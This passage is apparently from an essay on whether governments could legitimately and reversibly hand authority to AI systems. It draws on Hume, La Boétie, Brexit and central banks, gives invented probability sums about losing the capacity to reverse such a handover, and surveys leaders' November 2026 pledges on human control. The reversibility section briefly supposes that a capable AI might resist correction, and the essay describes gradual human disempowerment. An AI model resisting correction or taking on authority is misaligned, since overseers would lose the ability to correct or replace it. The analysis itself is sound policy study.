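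David Hume rejected even the weaker claim. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving the country, so his staying doesn't show that he consents to its government. Hume compares him to a passenger who was carried onto a ship asleep and can't leave it at sea. The passenger's lack of warning matters here as much as his lack of a way out.

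In a gradual transfer to AI, voters choose leaders who then adopt an AI system, rely on it more over time, and eventually stop checking its decisions. The voters agreed to be governed by those leaders, and perhaps to the use of AI, but not to a government with no human in charge. They could still object if they found out. Hume argued that silence can imply consent only when people believe the matter depends on their choice. Most Americans in the Verasight poll felt they had little or no say over AI, so by Hume's test most of their silence isn't consent.

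Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, has raised a similar complaint in court. According to DW, she says she was not told that the avatar would become a minister, and her lawyer argues that her contract covered only one purpose. The government rejects the claim. Whatever the court decides, Albanians who used the chatbot to find a birth certificate were in a comparable position, because accepting its help with a form didn't mean accepting it as a judge of public tenders.

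The officials who adopted each new system chose freely, but they could give away only their own discretion, which they held on the public's behalf. A housing officer who stops reading applications has stopped doing the job, and that doesn't give the software a right to decide them.

Re-electing a government is better evidence of consent than silence, at least if voters knew about the automation and another party offered to reverse it. Even then, many people would have voted mainly on taxes or health care, though a supporter of gradual change can fairly answer that this is true of almost everything governments do. The office of British prime minister developed in the eighteenth century without a referendum or founding law, and hardly anyone now thinks it illegitimate for that reason. It became legitimate as parliament, and later a wider electorate, gained the power to remove the prime minister.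 An AI system that gradually acquired authority could perhaps become legitimate in the same way, but only after somebody acknowledged that it was governing.

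## Whether the handover could be reversed

Parliament can remove a British prime minister in one evening partly because somebody else is ready to do the job. The opposition has a leader, paid by the state since 1937, and a shadow cabinet whose members follow each department and explain what they would do differently. If an AI system had set the national budget for ten years, parliament might still have the right to remove it but have nobody ready to take over.

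Version A of the budget law makes the handover revocable, because a majority in parliament can repeal the law on any sitting day, but no law could guarantee that the handover is reversible. A law can settle who may end an arrangement, and courts can enforce it. It can also require the finance ministry to keep fifty budget planners, but it can't make them good at a job they no longer do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how people might delegate one decision after another, each time for a good reason, until "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared". They don't think delegation has to end this way. People who can still change the arrangement, and have something to replace the system with, haven't lost control just because a machine does the work.

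A country may also be able to reverse a handover that it has no legal right to revoke. Under version C, a country that had kept a fully staffed budget office could return to budgets written by humans within weeks, but only by breaking the law.

### What people need in order to stop

To take authority back, people have to notice that things are going wrong, decide to end the arrangement, get that decision carried out, and then govern without the system. They could lose any of these abilities even if the law stayed the same.

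People will notice some failures quickly and without expert help, such as a pension that doesn't arrive. Slow failures, such as bridges that get slightly too little maintenance every year, show up only in statistics, and the budget system might produce most of those. If it underestimates how fast bridges wear out, it will spend too little on them, and the same mistake will make its annual report show them in good condition. An independent engineer could catch this, unless the government had stopped employing engineers because the system's estimates were usually better.

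Deciding to stop is harder when the best advice about stopping comes from the system itself. Members of parliament would want to know what repeal would cost, and the system might estimate €3 billion in the first year. Even if the estimate was honest, the cost could rise every year as more offices came to depend on the system, so honest advice would increasingly favour keeping it. Members whose region received €200 million a year more under the system's formula than it had from parliament would probably vote against repeal too, whatever they thought of AI.

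Contracts and file formats could delay a repeal for years after a vote to stop, even if the AI system followed every instruction. The supplier's contract might have six years to run, and the records might be in a format that only the supplier's software can read. Tax offices and hospitals might consult the system thousands of times a day, so switching it off would stop their work too. A capable AI system might also resist correction. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

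Finally, reversing the handover would require people to do the work themselves, and people lose skills they don't use. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who were used to having AI help with colonoscopies. Working without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. Something else may have changed at the clinics, but the drop came within months. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that people usually take over from an automatic system when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual but have had less practice. A finance ministry would probably be in the same position, because it would be taking the budget back during a crisis.

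But the ministry would only have to produce a tolerable budget, not match the AI, and it could start by repeating the last one. Spain ran on its 2023 budget through 2024 and 2025 because its parliament couldn't agree on a new one. A country that did the same would have a year or two to train planners. No such stopgap exists for individual decisions, such as which of this week's applicants should get a flat.

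### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose each of these four capacities has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year. The figure is invented because nobody has measured how quickly a country loses such capacities. The calculation only shows how the risks combine.

If the capacities fail independently, the chance that all four survive is

one year: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 81 per cent

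ten years: 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13 per cent

So a country that looks quite safe each year will probably have lost at least one of them within a decade.

If the four capacities always fail together, perhaps because they all depend on the same experienced officials, there is a 5 per cent chance each year of losing them all. The chance that they survive ten years is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

Suppose a country needs four capacities to reverse the handover. It must be able to recognise a bad budget, vote to end the system, switch it off and do the planning itself. If each capacity has a 40 per cent chance of failing and they all fail together, the country has a 60 per cent chance of keeping all four and a 40 per cent chance of keeping none. If they fail independently, the chance of keeping all four drops to about 13 per cent, but the chance of losing all four is only about 3 per cent, and the chance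 of keeping at least three is about 47 per cent. A country with three may be able to rebuild the fourth, while a country that has lost all four has none left to help it recover the others. For example, a parliament that can still recognise a bad budget, vote to end the system and have it switched off can also pay to train new planners.

Real capacities would fall somewhere in between. A ministry that loses its planners becomes worse at both writing a good budget and noticing a bad one. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn against multiplying their own estimates for different kinds of catastrophe without a reason to think them independent. The calculation is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every loss as permanent. As they point out, a society that hasn't recovered by a particular date may still recover later.

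Money is probably better spent on improving all four capacities than on perfecting one. If failures are independent, making one capacity completely safe raises the chance that all four last ten years only from 13 to 21 per cent, while raising each from 95 to 99 per cent a year brings it to 67 per cent. An excellent team of reserve planners, for example, offers little protection if parliament can't tell when it needs them.

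### Refusing to serve a government that runs itself

La Boétie's remedy doesn't depend on parliament. If people stop serving a ruler, he thought, the ruler falls.

Widespread refusal to cooperate helped reverse a seizure of power in Berlin in March 1920, when right-wing troops took the city and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, central bank officials wouldn't pay out money on his signature, and a general strike cut off transport, gas and electricity. Kapp gave up within five days.

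An automated treasury would pay any ruler who had the right passwords. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that large numbers of AI agents could rival a skilled workforce, "effectively turning capital into labor". Their subject is competition between states, in which a large population used to be a source of power. Within a state, the same change would let a ruler govern with the cooperation of fewer people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI surveillance might make possible an "unshakable totalitarian regime". La Boétie's lovers of liberty could not tell who shared their views. With AI surveillance, the government could find out who held such views while citizens still could not.

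Part of a strike like the one against Kapp would still work, because data centres need electricity and people to repair them. Suppose 300 technicians keep a government's computers running, where 60,000 officials used to do the work by hand. If the technicians walk out, the work stops, so each of them has far more power than an ordinary clerk had. But paying each technician a million euros would cost the government €300 million, while paying each official the same would cost €60 billion. The government could also watch 300 people much more easily. The public would then depend on a small, well-paid group that might not share its complaints.

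La Boétie's remedy, mass refusal to serve the ruler, becomes less reliable as a government needs fewer people. It would fail completely only if machines also did the repairs and generated the electricity. No government is close to that, and a general strike would still paralyse any country.

Automation could also make a handover easier to reverse. If parliament repealed the budget law and controlled the computers, it could change their instructions overnight, whereas 60,000 officials who preferred the old rules might delay the change for years. Automation strengthens whoever controls the machines, so it helps citizens if those in control accept the vote but hurts them if a government wants to ignore it.

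### Interest rates, emergencies and Brexit

Governments have taken powers back from human delegates before, at very different costs.

Control of interest rates is among the easiest powers to take back. The British government gave it to the Bank of England in 1997, but the Treasury kept a power to give the Bank orders in extreme economic circumstances. It has never used that power. The Treasury has its own economists, who follow the same data, so a finance minister could announce a new rate tomorrow.

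The harm would come afterwards, if lenders and businesses expected the minister to tolerate more inflation. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and pressed for lower rates while prices were rising. Official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022, although high world energy prices were partly to blame. Reversal is partly meant to be painful, because governments delegate interest rates to stop themselves cutting them before an election. A defender of an AI budget could make the same argument about spending. But a central bank has a narrow task and usually a published target, while a budget involves choices between nearly all of a government's goals, and voters need to be able to change their minds about those.

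Countries that use the euro gave up more, because they no longer have their own currency. In July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms for a bailout. About a week later, their government accepted terms that were at least as strict. The banks were shut, and the government had not prepared another currency to use if it refused.

Ending emergency powers usually takes few new skills, because the ordinary ministries, courts and parliament are still there. The obstacle is more often the person who holds the powers. Under an American law of 1976, Congress could end a national emergency by a simple majority in both houses. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling in an immigration case forced Congress to change the procedure so that the president could veto such a vote. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed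 the resolution, and the House of Representatives fell short of the two-thirds it needed to overrule him. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two-thirds of both houses instead of a simple majority, although Congress never decided that emergencies ought to be harder to end.

Britain's departure from the European Union was expensive, even though the right to leave was clear. The EU's treaties let any member withdraw, and 52 per cent of British voters chose to leave in June 2016. Britain left in January 2020, after spending at least £4.4 billion on preparations. The EU had negotiated Britain's trade agreements for more than forty years, so the government had to build a team of negotiators and hired a former New Zealand trade official to lead it. The government also put off border checks on EU food several times, and physical checks began only in 2024.

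After Britain voted to leave the European Union, Parliament had to decide what should replace membership. Leave voters wanted different things, and in 2019 members of parliament rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times. Members who wanted to repeal an AI budget law could be divided in the same way. Some might want the old finance ministry back, others a newer AI system, and others a citizens' assembly, so a majority could oppose the present system without agreeing on a replacement.

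Brexit is a partly encouraging precedent because a country reversed a delegation of authority that had lasted for decades. But Britain had kept its own parliament, courts, tax authority and civil service throughout. A country that had let an AI system replace its officials would have to take back authority without them.

### What safeguards would cost

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless parliament renews it. This makes it easier to stop, because opponents don't need a majority for repeal. But renewal can become routine. In 2001 the US Congress passed sixteen surveillance powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Such clauses do sometimes work, though. The other two powers remained temporary and lapsed in 2020, when Congress failed to agree on renewing them.

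Sunset clauses work only if the country can live with the law expiring. After Brexit, the British government proposed that most of the EU laws it had copied into British law should expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep them. Officials kept finding more of these laws, and the count rose from about 2,400 to about 4,800. In May 2023 the government gave up the automatic deadline and instead listed about 600 laws to scrap. Similarly, if an AI budget system's mandate expired and nobody else could write a budget, parliament would almost certainly renew it. Even when a sunset clause works, hospitals and schools can't plan far beyond a date on which the method for funding them might change.

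Reserved powers let elected politicians overrule the system without abolishing it, as the Treasury can overrule the Bank of England, but ministers can misuse them. A minister who may change the housing budget "in exceptional circumstances" might use that power to send money to marginal districts just before an election. To limit such misuse, Parliament could require the minister to publish reasons for each order and make each order expire after three months.

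The opposite danger is that nobody ever uses the power to overrule an AI system. British monarchs still have the legal power to refuse a bill, but none has done so since 1708, and a refusal today would cause a constitutional crisis. That disuse made Britain more democratic, but if ministers went thirty years without overruling an AI system, their country would become less democratic, and the first minister to try might look as reckless as a monarch who refused a bill today.

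Keeping human staff is the most direct way to preserve the ability to govern without the AI system, but they need real work to stay in practice. The government could give them ten of the forty housing districts, different ones each year, which would also let auditors compare the system's results with theirs. Suppose the system can house 10,000 families a year with €500 million, and the ten districts get a quarter of the money. The system would house 2,500 families there. If human planners housed 5 per cent fewer, 125 fewer families would get homes each year, and the government would also have to pay the planners' salaries.

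That is hard to defend to the 125 families. The best defence is that the planners protect everyone if the system fails. A city pays firefighters on days without fires for the same reason. Planners could instead write a complete shadow budget each year that never took effect. No family would lose a home, but the planners would never find out whether their budget worked, and a government looking for savings would be tempted to cut them first. Wuttke and colleagues found that people dislike dependence on AI when researchers describe it to them, but that doesn't mean they would keep paying for planners to avoid it.

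A trial period lets people test an AI system while the old institution still exists. Stockholm tested a charge for driving into the city from January to July 2006, then switched it off. Traffic fell during the trial and rose again afterwards. By the September referendum, voters had seen the city both with and without the charge, and a vote against would have left it off. A narrow majority of the city's voters supported the charge, which had been unpopular before the trial, and it came back in 2007.

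A trial of an AI budget would be less informative, because many of a budget's effects take longer than seven months to appear. A company that wanted the permanent contract would also have a strong reason to put its best people on the trial. A short trial is easy to reverse because nobody has had time to forget how to do the work, so a successful return to human budgets after one year would show very little about whether a return would succeed after fifteen.

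Regular drills would test whether the handover could be reversed. Once every few years, the government could run the housing budget without the AI system for three months. Some families would wait longer, and officials would make mistakes that the system would have avoided. But while it could still turn the system back on, the government would learn which records it couldn't open and which jobs nobody could do. If ministers cancelled a drill because it had become too dangerous, parliament would learn that the handover could no longer be reversed.

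Combining these measures would protect more than one capacity, but their burdens would add up. If an AI system were only slightly better than human planners, its benefits might not justify those burdens. The benefits of a much better system could easily outweigh them, but people would also be more reluctant to spend three months without it.

### What leaders promised in November 2026

Rost treats people's ability to correct a system or shut it down as one condition of acceptable AI government. Several world leaders endorsed human control in November 2026, but their statements committed governments to very little.

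On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails on which he wants international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

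Burnham hopes countries will agree to a "Manchester Compact" on this basis while Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. So far the compact is only a British aim and binds no other country. Britain promised some steps itself, including a cabinet committee on AI and proposals for international standards before the G20 summit in Miami. Burnham asked AI companies only for openness and responsibility.

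The statement is mainly about AI that could improve itself without human direction. Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future. A government that introduced version A could claim to respect this principle because parliament can repeal the law, even though the principle sounds like an objection to AI rule. The guardrails cover noticing a problem and stepping in, but they don't require a country to keep anyone who could do the system's job.

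The American and Chinese commitment is narrower and less certain. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, Bessent said the agreement covered "major" military operations, which would leave out many decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

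The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it reports no reply from Trump on the point. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. The two governments had made a more practical agreement in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

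Even if both presidents accepted Bessent's version, "involved" could mean very little. An officer who approves every target a system proposes is involved in the decision, just as the housing minister who signs every plan unread is involved in the budget. The agreement would also apply only to armed forces, so either country could still have an AI system set its taxes and then dismiss everyone who knew how to set them.
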